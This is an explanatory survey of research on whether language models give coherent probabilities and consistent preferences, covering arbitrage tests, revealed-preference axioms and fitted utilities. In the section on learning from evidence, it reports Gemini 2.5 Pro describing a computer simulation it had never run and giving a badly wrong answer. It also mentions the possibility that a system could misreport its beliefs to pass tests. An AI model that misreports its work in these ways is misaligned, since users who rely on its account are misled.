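The sizes of the stakes may add up to no more than 1. Within that limit, the program finds the stakes that maximize the smallest of these gains, and that maximum is the arbitrage profit.

Andrews and Sarkar give an example from forecasts of a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1. The probability of a return between −1 and 1 should be the sum of these, 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167. Suppose a ticket on a range costs the model's probability for that range and pays 1 if the return falls in it. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range for a total of 0.2611, and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls in the wide range, the bettor collects a third on one of the narrow ranges and owes a third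 on the wide one. If it falls outside, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps 0.0111 in both cases.

This profit is also the distance between the model's probabilities and the nearest coherent set, which is 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056. Each of these differs from the model's number by 0.0111. No coherent set is closer, because the three changes together must close a gap of 0.0334, so at least one of them must be at least a third of that.

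The same holds for any set of events. Under any coherent probabilities qᵢ, the bettor's average gain is Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ). A sure gain cannot exceed this average, and with a total stake of 1, the average cannot exceed the largest difference between a qᵢ and the matching pᵢ. So the arbitrage profit is never more than the largest gap between the stated probabilities and the nearest coherent set. Some set of bets always earns this full amount, by the minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory. An arbitrage profit of 0.01 therefore means that making the forecasts coherent would require moving at least one of them by at least a percentage point.

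### Fifteen models on the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar picked two stocks on each of 50 trading dates in late 2025, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they gave a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not the company's name. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones, and the model estimated the probability of each event in a separate session. With all the variations described below, the study collected 365,100 answers from 15 models.

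The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding could explain a profit of no more than 0.00005. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average profit of 0.1994, almost a hundred times as much. On a typical stock-day, making its forecasts coherent would have required changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

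The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). The scores ranged from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Part of the contrast comes from the scales. A perfectly coherent model has an arbitrage profit of zero, but even a forecaster who always gave the true probability would have a substantial Brier score on stock returns, because luck plays such a large part in them. If an event has a true probability of 0.4, a forecaster who gives 0.4 scores 0.24 on average, and one who gives 0.5 scores 0.25. Still, the difference in coherence was statistically clear for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while the difference in accuracy was clear for only 32.

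The models' rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order, so the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Some of the models may have seen the actual returns in training, which would distort their accuracy scores but not their coherence scores.

### What changes a model's coherence

Andrews and Sarkar ran their further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B. They first added questions that linked two stocks, such as the probability that both would fall sharply on the same day, and the average profit rose by 0.0024. Adding questions can only raise the profit, since each new answer is another chance for a contradiction, so the researchers also compared linked and dispersed sets of eight questions. Only in the linked sets did some of the joint events add up exactly to one of the single events. Profits were higher in the linked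 sets, by 0.0010 for questions about two stocks and by 0.0021 for questions about two days.

Asking about several events in one query made the model more coherent when the query paired an event with its opposite, and less coherent when it paired events with little logical connection. When all 14 events appeared in one query, incoherence fell to about the level that rounding would produce. So the model could produce coherent probabilities when asked for all of them together, but it usually did not when asked for them separately.

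Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of this model's answers were identical in all five repetitions, which left few random errors to cancel. Averaging can never make the average profit worse, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

Other text in the prompt also affected the model's coherence. Coherence improved when the prompt listed how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range. It got much worse when the prompt told the model to count them itself and then apply its judgement, or when the prompt included a news headline about the company. The researchers also tested seven short notes from the person asking, adding one at a time. Most of them raised incoherence, even a remark about having had coffee that morning. The largest increases, up to about tenfold, came from a note that the person's gut feeling was "around 70%" and from one expressing optimism.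 The optimistic note accompanied all 14 questions, so a coherent forecaster who treated it as evidence about the stock would have adjusted all 14 answers consistently.

### Forecasts of world events

Stock returns are an unusual subject, and only one model was tested on all of these variations. An earlier study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), used ordinary forecasting questions from prediction markets and news articles. It used ten checks, built from groups of related questions. One check requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to sum to 1. Another requires the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, to equal the probability of both P and Q.

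Their measure is also an arbitrage profit, but against a market whose prices move on a logarithmic scale, so it penalizes incoherence more heavily when probabilities are near 0 or 1. Suppose one forecaster gives an event and its negation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.89 and 0.01. Both totals differ from 1 by 0.1, and the linear program gives both a profit of 0.05. The logarithmic measure gives about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. The heavier penalty seems right for rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 11% matters far more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

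Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if the violation was at least as bad as the pair of probabilities 0.5 and 0.6. On the prediction-market questions, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks, 56% of the checks with reworded questions and 41% of the conditional checks. Forecasters that violated the conditional check more were also less accurate, with a correlation of 0.92 between violations and the Brier score. Other checks predicted accuracy poorly. On questions from news articles, the correlation for negation was −0.36. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation check perfectly, so passing one simple check is weak evidence of accuracy. The researchers also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy chosen checks. It did better on those checks, but it did not reliably do better on others or become more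 accurate.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether three language models contradicted themselves on questions about politics, economics and technology. They reworded a question, asked about an event and its complement, or asked about a nested series of events, such as a share price falling below $150, $140, $130 and so on. Each test had ten scenarios. When each question was asked in a separate chat, all three models contradicted themselves in more than half the scenarios on almost every test. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. The model also gave a 35% chance of a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan by a certain date, and an 88% chance of no such blockade.

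These failure rates exaggerate the problem somewhat. Filbry and colleagues counted even tiny deviations as violations, and each nested series had 15 pairs of answers that could be in the wrong order. The models also answered with some randomness, so asking an identical question twice could have produced two different numbers. And one rewording replaced "block" with "strike down" in a question about courts and postal voting rules, although a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. But these factors don't explain errors as large as the one about Taiwan.

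When the researchers asked the same questions within a single chat, where the model could see its earlier answers, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. GPT-OSS-120B had also improved when it received all the stock questions together.

### Shared and individual errors

The first systematic tests suggested that language models share a human bias. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA 2 about 24 pairs of events and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B without A) − P(A or B). As psychologists had found in people, the sums stayed close to zero when they had equal numbers of added and subtracted terms, and moved further away as the added terms outnumbered the subtracted ones.

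Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with the Bayesian Sampler theory, in which a person judges a probability by imagining a few cases and combining the result with a prior that favours middling values. The prior pulls judgements towards 0.5. Suppose the person imagines eight cases and the prior counts as one extra success and one extra failure. A probability θ then becomes 0.8θ + 0.1 on average. If the probability of A is 0.3, that of B without A is 0.2, and that of "A or B" is 0.5, the average judgements will be 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The first two add up to 0.60, when they should add up to the third. Larger models in the study were more coherent than smaller ones, but none was fully coherent.

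Potash tested seven models from 2026 by comparing each model's direct answers with those implied by its other answers, and found no bias that all seven shared. Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers tended to be too high by this standard and Gemini 3.8 Flash's too low, but for most models the errors varied from item to item far more than they leaned in one direction. A user therefore cannot correct them by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Potash used different questions from Zhu and Griffiths, so the bias in the older models may not have disappeared.

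The best models in Potash's test were close to coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the implied ones by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Nearly all models did well when the prompt stated every number and the item needed only a short calculation. They had the most trouble when the prompt described the evidence in words like "usually" and the claim depended on several linked facts. On those items, the average gap was equivalent to the one between 50% and about 69% for Haiku, and between 50% and about 54% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

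Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model. Direct answers with a large gap were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with a small gap. This is partly arithmetic, since two numbers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth, but a user can still use the gap to find suspicious answers without knowing the right ones. Deciding which number to trust is harder. When the two answers clearly disagreed, the implied one was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

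### Learning from evidence

Filbry and colleagues also tested how well models update their credences in an invented setting called ProteinWorld, where a model has to identify a protein from experiments and the prompt supplies all the necessary probabilities. In one example, four proteins began equally likely and an experiment gave a reading of −1.47. The likelihood of this reading was 0.354 for the first protein, 0.012 for the second and almost zero for the other two. By Bayes' rule, the credence in the first protein should become 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967. Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 when it had to reply immediately, and 0.967 when it could write out its reasoning first.

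The pattern was similar over whole series of experiments. The researchers also had models try to identify an animal in Twenty Questions, and compared each model's credences with those obtained by applying Bayes' rule to the model's own judgements about single questions. In both settings, models that replied immediately ended with a probability for the right hypothesis at least 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian player's. When it reasoned first, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal player in the simple version of ProteinWorld, and its updates in Twenty Questions stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

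A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the answer, so solving it requires a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the right method but could not run it. In one example, it described a simulation it had not run and gave a protein a probability of 0.847, when the correct value was about 0.261. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and answered 0.266.

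Reasoning and tools can therefore remove much of the error from a well-defined calculation, but more reasoning does not always help. The models Potash tested all reasoned before answering, and when different wordings of the same question led a model to reason for longer, its answers were no more coherent.

### Do separate conversations belong to one agent?

Most of these tests treat answers from separate conversations as the credences of a single agent. Suppose Ann's credence in rain is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.3. A bettor can make a sure profit by trading with both, even though each may be coherent. If two conversations with a model are like two people, the tests reveal disagreement rather than irrationality. Filbry and colleagues take a similar view. Most contradictions disappeared within a single chat, so they suggest that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a lasting representation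 shared between chats.

To measure how far conversations diverge, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed, so a model's credence can be partly specific to one conversation. But answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions that followed another, so the conversations had a good deal in common.

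The comparison with Ann and Ben fits GPT-OSS-120B poorly. Ann and Ben disagree about the same question, whereas this model nearly always gave the same answer when Andrews and Sarkar repeated a question. Its contradictions were between answers to different questions, and the same weights produced all of those answers. Even a perfect text predictor can give conflicting answers to differently worded versions of a question, as in the earlier example of the painting that one author calls a forgery and another calls genuine.

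Andrews proposes giving the model a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, and testing for coherence only within that role, because it is unclear whether a model should give the same probabilities in different roles. Andrews and Sarkar used separate sessions because real users ask their questions separately. A company that collects a model's forecasts from many conversations and acts on all of them will be harmed by any contradictions, whether or not philosophers would count the conversations as one agent.

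### Do stated probabilities reveal beliefs?

A model might state coherent probabilities that are unrelated to how it acts. According to a summary in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a system has beliefs only if it meets conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The use condition requires the supposed belief to be connected to what the system does, and in some experiments that connection is weak. When *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) asked a model for the probabilities of its own choices, the answers implied a different demand curve from the one its actual choices produced.

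Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Most questions asked for a decision and some for a probability. They then tested whether a single hidden number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict all 16 answers to a case. It predicted them well for highly capable models. In the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

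If a model should act whenever the chance of an event exceeds one third, then above that threshold it should also accept a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it does not. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was worded as a bet, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated probability reflects all the information that influences its decision. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses the disease in only some of them. If the diagnosed patients turn out to be ill more often than the others, the decisions drew on information that the stated probability left out. The researchers found evidence of this in all 16 combinations of model and medical task they tested.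 Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but only by about 5% or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1.

The models whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities did not always state the most coherent probabilities. Yamin and colleagues also caution that passing their tests would not prove that a model holds the beliefs it reports, because a sophisticated enough system could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

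## How consistent are the preferences and choices of language models?

A model's choices depend on what it prefers as well as on what it believes, so coherent probabilities do not guarantee consistent choices. Economists usually study preferences through what people buy, which reveals what they prefer among the things they could afford.

### Two shopping trips

Suppose a shopper has $10 a week to spend on coffee and tea. In the first week, a packet of coffee costs $1 and a packet of tea costs $2, and the shopper buys two of coffee and four of tea. In the second week, the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys four of coffee and two of tea. Each basket cost $10 in the week the shopper bought it, but would have cost only $8 in the other week. So each week the shopper turned down the other, cheaper basket. If they would rather have more coffee and tea than less, their choice in the first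 week shows that they prefer the first basket, and their choice in the second week shows the opposite.

These purchases violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Basket A is revealed preferred to basket B if the shopper bought A when they could have afforded B, or if a chain of such purchases leads from A to B. If A is revealed preferred to B, GARP requires that the shopper never buy B when A is cheaper.

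The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and increasing utility function explains all of them. So if purchases satisfy GARP, no further test of them could show that they are inconsistent with maximising utility. De Finetti's theorem provides the same kind of guarantee for credences.

Choices either pass GARP or fail it, and *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) notes that rich data on individuals almost always contain some violations. Economists therefore measure how serious the violations are with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. They count a rejected basket as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and the index is the largest e at which no violation remains. Here each rejected basket cost 80% of the budget, so the index is 0.8. The shopper behaves like someone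 with stable preferences who wastes up to a fifth of their money. An index of 1 means there were no violations, apart from borderline cases where a rejected basket cost exactly the whole budget.

### GPT-3.5 goes shopping

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first such test on a language model. GPT-3.5 divided 100 points between two goods at each of 25 pairs of prices. The task had four versions, with different pairs of goods: two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for itself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. Over 100 runs of each version, GPT-3.5's average index was between 0.997 and 0.999. People who did the same tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985.

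The original prompt gave prices in the form "1 point = X units". When the researchers changed this to "Y points = 1 unit" and kept the budgets the same, GPT-3.5's average index fell to 0.698 for dividing money with a stranger and to about 0.9 for the other goods. It fell to between 0.780 and 0.908 when the model had to choose from 11 options. People's scores also fell, but by less. With the reworded prices, GPT-3.5 largely stopped buying more of whatever was cheaper. Chen and colleagues suggest that it defaulted to an even split because such splits are common in text about dividing things.

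The original test was less demanding than the scores suggest. It ruled out random choice, since 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random violated GARP. But a shopper who always spends half the budget on each good passes at any prices, because this rule maximises the product of the two quantities. A shopper who spends everything on the cheaper good also passes. With only two goods, any inconsistency shows up between some pair of purchases, so the test never involves the longer cycles that three or more goods make possible. Andrews expects GARP to be harder to satisfy with more goods and more budgets.

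GPT-3.5 may well have been following one simple rule for splitting points rather than four sets of preferences. Chen and colleagues estimated how much weight it gave to each good, and found weights between 0.50 and 0.51 in all four versions. The model divided money between itself and a stranger in almost the same way as it divided points between meat and tomatoes. People gave a weight of 0.735 to their own payment and the rest to the stranger's.

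The index depends on which budgets the researchers happen to use, and *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) gives an example in which a consumer's preferences become less stable while the index improves.

Seror (2025) set a harder test in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, using five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, a model chose from a list of 100 combinations of answers, under a constraint that forced trade-offs between the answers, as prices do between goods. None of the 39 models, mostly from 2024, was fully consistent. Seven scored higher than 95% of simulated random choosers, though about two would have done so by luck, and 30 did not beat 90% of them. Each list was a random sample, so it may sometimes have left out the combination that a consistent model would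 have chosen, which is partly why Seror compared the models with random choosers.

### Do larger models have more coherent values?

Most things that people care about have no price. To study preferences over such things, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked each model to pick the one it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". They asked most questions repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders.

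With three outcomes, there are eight ways to choose one from each pair, and two of them form a cycle. A model that chose at random would therefore produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The measured rate of cycles fell sharply as models grew, and was below 1% for the largest.

Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Because choices vary, they gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

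Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. The larger the model, the more accurately its fitted utilities predicted comparisons that the researchers had left out of the fitting. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, challenged this conclusion by varying the outcomes. Someone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a ladder from worst to best. A ladder about an illness, for instance, might run from slight relief to a complete cure. They kept 100 ladders after checking that the steps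 were in a clear order.

Each model compared every step of each ladder with 30 fixed outcomes, 20 times per pair. As the steps improve, a model should never become less likely to choose them over the same fixed outcome. On average, only 59.5% of the series (one ladder compared with one fixed outcome) met this condition. The models could distinguish better steps from worse ones, since they chose the better of two steps on the same ladder 97.3% of the time. A drop in the likelihood of choosing the ladder's step can therefore amount to a cycle, in which, for example, the model chooses step 4 over the fixed outcome, the fixed outcome over step 5, and step 5 over step 4.

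The researchers ran six models both with and without reasoning before the answer. The table gives the percentage of series without a drop.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, reasoning made more difference than size. Nano, the smallest, did better with reasoning than the full model did without it, and Mini beat the full model both with and without reasoning. The evidence from other families is weaker, since Claude and Nemotron gained only a little from reasoning and GLM-4.5 got worse. Ajayi and colleagues also warn that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

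The test is strict, because a single small drop anywhere on a ladder counts as failure. If drops occurred independently, a rate of about 8% at each of the six steps up would produce the average score. A model could also score 100% without responding to the ladder at all, by choosing the fixed outcome every time. Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, had unusually flat results. With reasoning, its choices showed a clear trend up the ladder in only 58% of series. The lowest score, 10.1%, went to a version of GLM-4.5 without fine-tuning. That score was computed from token probabilities, so even a tiny drop would have counted.

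The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because a model can rank very different outcomes consistently and still be unreliable about similar ones. Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes differ widely, so many of the choices between them are easy, such as the choice between a kayak and an asteroid. Neighbouring steps of a ladder are close together, so small errors can reverse their order.

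### The axioms of expected utility

Neither cycles nor ladders test how a model handles risk. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four axioms from which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility:

- Completeness says that an agent can compare any two options. The researchers asked each question in both orders and counted a changed preference as a violation.
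- Transitivity rules out cycles. One set of questions compared telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that causes a death, and staying silent and letting someone die.
- Continuity says that some mixture of a better and a worse prize is exactly as good as a prize in between. The models chose between $20 for certain and a lottery between $30 and $10, while the chance of $30 rose from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. A consistent chooser changes over to the lottery only once.
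- Independence says that mixing both options with the same third prize should not reverse a preference. Someone who prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, if the alternative is $10 in both cases.

Models of different families and sizes satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. Models that answered immediately were so inconsistent that Tak and colleagues called it "fundamentally ungrounded" to use them in economic settings.

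Part of this improvement probably comes from better arithmetic. In the tests of continuity and independence, the prompt told the model to maximise its monetary gain. The lottery between $30 and $10 is then better whenever the chance of $30 exceeds one half, which a model can calculate. Passing these tests shows that a model can follow an instruction and do the sum, but it is little evidence about the model's own preferences. The questions about completeness and transitivity did not always include such a goal.

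Reasoning did not make the models' prices consistent. Tak and colleagues asked for the lowest price at which a model would sell an object, such as a mug, and the highest price it would pay for one. People usually want more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. Every model tested was, on average, willing to pay more for an object than it would sell it for. Suppose a model would pay up to $8 for a mug but would sell it for $6. A trader could sell it a mug for $8, buy the mug back for $6 and repeat, using the model as a money pump. The human pattern is often called a bias, but traders can't exploit it this way. The researchers suggest that training models to be helpful may have taught them to set generous prices.

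### Order and wording

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. Each model answered with a single token, without reasoning. The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive, and they avoided investments that were worse in both respects. But how strongly a model preferred an option could depend on the option's place in the list and on whether a clearly inferior third option was included.

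These shifts matter only in close decisions. A language model gives every possible token a score. At the standard setting, the probability of answering "A" instead of "B" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the score of "A" minus the score of "B". Suppose that changing the order of the options reduces d by 0.5. If d was 4, the probability of "A" falls only from 98% to 97%. If d was 0.2, it falls from 55% to 43%, and "B" becomes the more likely answer.

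Language models' decisions can often be close enough for the order of the options to tip them. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed experiments in which models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B chose between two texts, for example two descriptions of a product. Across 27 runs, the models chose the text listed first between 11% and 92% of the time. In the runs where both orders could be compared, the order decided about 42% of the choices. GPT-3.5 did the same comparison twice in one day and chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other.

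Some of this bias is toward an option's letter rather than its position. *GYROval* (2026) reviews studies of the problem, including one that found a preference for the label "A" in 43 models even when the options were in random order. Neither telling the models about the random order nor having them reason step by step eliminated the preference. The review concludes that the one remedy for models that return only text is to ask with the options in different orders.

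*CCD-Bench* (2025) seems to contradict these results. It gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas with ten possible responses each, and the position of a response had a negligible effect on how often the models chose it. But this result pools all 17 models, so one model's bias toward early options could have cancelled out another's bias toward late ones.

Preferences can be quite stable once researchers average over both orders of the options. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's answers correlated strongly across seven languages, and also when the questions were reworded, contained typing errors or used different option labels. GPT-3.5 may have had trouble with reworded prices because it misunderstood them, a problem that a choice between two plainly described outcomes avoids.

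### Noise, indifference or a role?

Inconsistent answers don't always show inconsistent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that answers "A" regardless of the order of the options may be expressing indifference, because the question gives it no other way to do so. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. Treating such answers as a 50/50 preference also made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

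This explanation fits Buchanan and Foster's finding that order matters most in close decisions. But it can't cover a wide range of prices, because GPT-4o presumably prefers more money to less and so could be exactly indifferent between the car and only one sum. If it answered "A" in both orders at $3,000 and again at $5,000, its preferences would have a gap that no single utility function could represent. The example gives only three sums, so it doesn't show how wide any such gap is. Someone who asks a model for advice normally asks once, in one order, and gets a definite recommendation whether or not the model is indifferent.

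Random noise also explains some cycles. An agent with perfectly stable preferences will occasionally produce a cycle if each choice has some chance of going the wrong way. Ajayi and colleagues reply that their models usually gave the same answer nearly every time a comparison was repeated. They add that noise would affect all topics equally, whereas the models did much worse on religion and personal freedom than on life and species. This second argument is weaker, because only one ladder dealt with religion and three with personal freedom, and noise would affect topics unequally if some contained more close decisions.

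A model's preferences can also depend on the role it is playing. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. It would make no sense to pool these answers and call the model incoherent. Roles can also reduce consistency within a batch of questions. Andrews cites a study in which personas such as "economist" made models substantially less likely to satisfy GARP. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act as if it were afraid, the role mostly replaced one set of preferences with another. The model almost never gambled, but its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly.

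Models do not always take these questions to be about their own preferences. Tak and colleagues print Qwen3-8B's reasoning about a choice between $20 and $30. The model reasoned that it could not receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

### What a fitted utility function shows

Afriat's theorem guarantees that consistent purchases fit some utility function, but they usually fit many. Suppose a shopper with $10 buys five packets of coffee and five of tea when both cost $1. They might always spend half their money on each, or always want equal amounts. If coffee rises to $2, the first rule predicts 2.5 packets of coffee and 5 of tea, and the second predicts about 3.3 of each. Both utility functions fit the original purchase perfectly, so we can't tell from the fit which one will predict the next purchase.

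Ajayi and colleagues make a similar criticism of the utilities in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues tested these utilities on new pairs that they had held back from the fitting, but the pairs came from the same 500 outcomes. A researcher can't use the fitted utility of "kayak" to predict the utility of a slightly better kayak without assuming something about what makes kayaks good.

The ladders supply such an assumption. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a formula in which each step up a ladder raises the chance that the model will choose the ladder's outcome, and tested the formula on comparisons that were not used to fit it. Given one trial in which the model chose that outcome and one in which it did not, the formula gave the first a higher probability about 92% of the time. When the steps were shuffled, it did so 66% of the time. A simple utility function therefore predicted the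 general direction of the models' choices well, but not where the drops would occur.

Fitted utilities predict a model's choices less well when the form of the question changes. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a museum. Even the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time. That is much better than chance when there are many paintings, but the predictions would still often be wrong.

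Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to GPT-4o's choices and calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They say the model may deny this preference when asked directly, but they regard the exchange rate as its implicit value and the denial as superficial. However, the exchange rate and the denial both come from the model's answers to questions, so neither shows what GPT-4o would do if it had to allocate medical aid between the two countries.

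## Is coming closer to a norm of rationality always an improvement?

GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts were far closer to coherence than Mistral Small 3.2's, but neither model was fully coherent. Coming close to some ideals has no benefit. As Jackson explains in *Settling the Unsettled*, the philosopher Julia Staffel contrasts getting a dream job, where the runner-up gets nothing, with learning a language, where every bit of progress helps. Staffel argues that becoming more coherent is like learning a language.

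In 1996 the philosopher Lyle Zynda defended a similar view by comparing a thinker to a machinist who has to make a cylinder. No lathe can cut a perfect cylinder, but the specification still determines which of two parts is better and gives the workshop a reason to buy a better lathe.

The comparison works because a rounder part fits its machine better. To apply it to credences, we need a measure of how close they are to coherence and a reason to think closer ones do their job better. Staffel considers two jobs: representing the world accurately and guiding action.

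### The straight path to coherence

Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.8 that it will rain and 0.4 that it will not. If it rains, the credences are wrong by 0.2 and 0.4, so the total squared error is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. If it stays dry, they are wrong by 0.8 and 0.6, and the total is 1.00.

The nearest coherent pair is 0.7 and 0.3, which takes 0.1 off each credence. The errors are now both 0.3 if it rains and both 0.7 if it stays dry. In each case their sum is unchanged, but the sum of their squares is smaller, because two numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest total square when they are equal. The total squared error falls by 0.02 in both cases, to 0.18 if it rains and 0.98 if it stays dry. Going only part of the way also helps. Taking an amount t off each credence changes the total by 2t² − 0.4t in both cases, which is a reduction for any t between 0 and 0.2.

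De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, proved a general version of this result. They measure incoherence by the distance to the nearest coherent credences, defined as how much more inaccurate someone with the coherent credences would expect the incoherent ones to be than their own. When inaccuracy is measured by squared error, this distance is the sum of the squared changes, here 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Moving any part of the way along the straight line to the nearest coherent credences reduces incoherence and improves accuracy however the facts turn out. The proof assumes that the measure of inaccuracy is convex, which roughly means that each further step away from the truth adds at least as much inaccuracy as the one before.

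Other routes to coherence have no such guarantee. The table gives the total squared error for several pairs of credences.

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.185 | 0.985 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last two pairs are coherent, but a forecaster who switched to either could lose accuracy. To be more accurate than the original whether or not it rains, a coherent pair must have a credence in rain between about 0.684 and 0.707.

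The result also depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the sizes of the changes without squaring them, 0.8 and 0.2 are as near to the original as 0.7 and 0.3, so moving to a nearest coherent pair could make the forecaster less accurate. De Bona and Staffel suggest that such conflicts can count against particular measures.

### Comparisons off the path

The theorem compares a set of credences only with others on its own straight path, so it doesn't rank most pairs of forecasters. Suppose the chance of rain is 80%. One forecaster has coherent credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, with an expected squared error of 0.50. Another has incoherent credences of 0.8 and 0.4, but a lower expected error of 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.36.

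A weaker connection with accuracy holds for every set of credences. In the first example, 0.02 was both the squared distance to coherence and the amount of accuracy that the forecaster could gain whatever happened. In general, a set's degree of incoherence on De Bona and Staffel's measures equals the largest gain in accuracy that some other set would guarantee. This holds even for measures of inaccuracy that are not convex.

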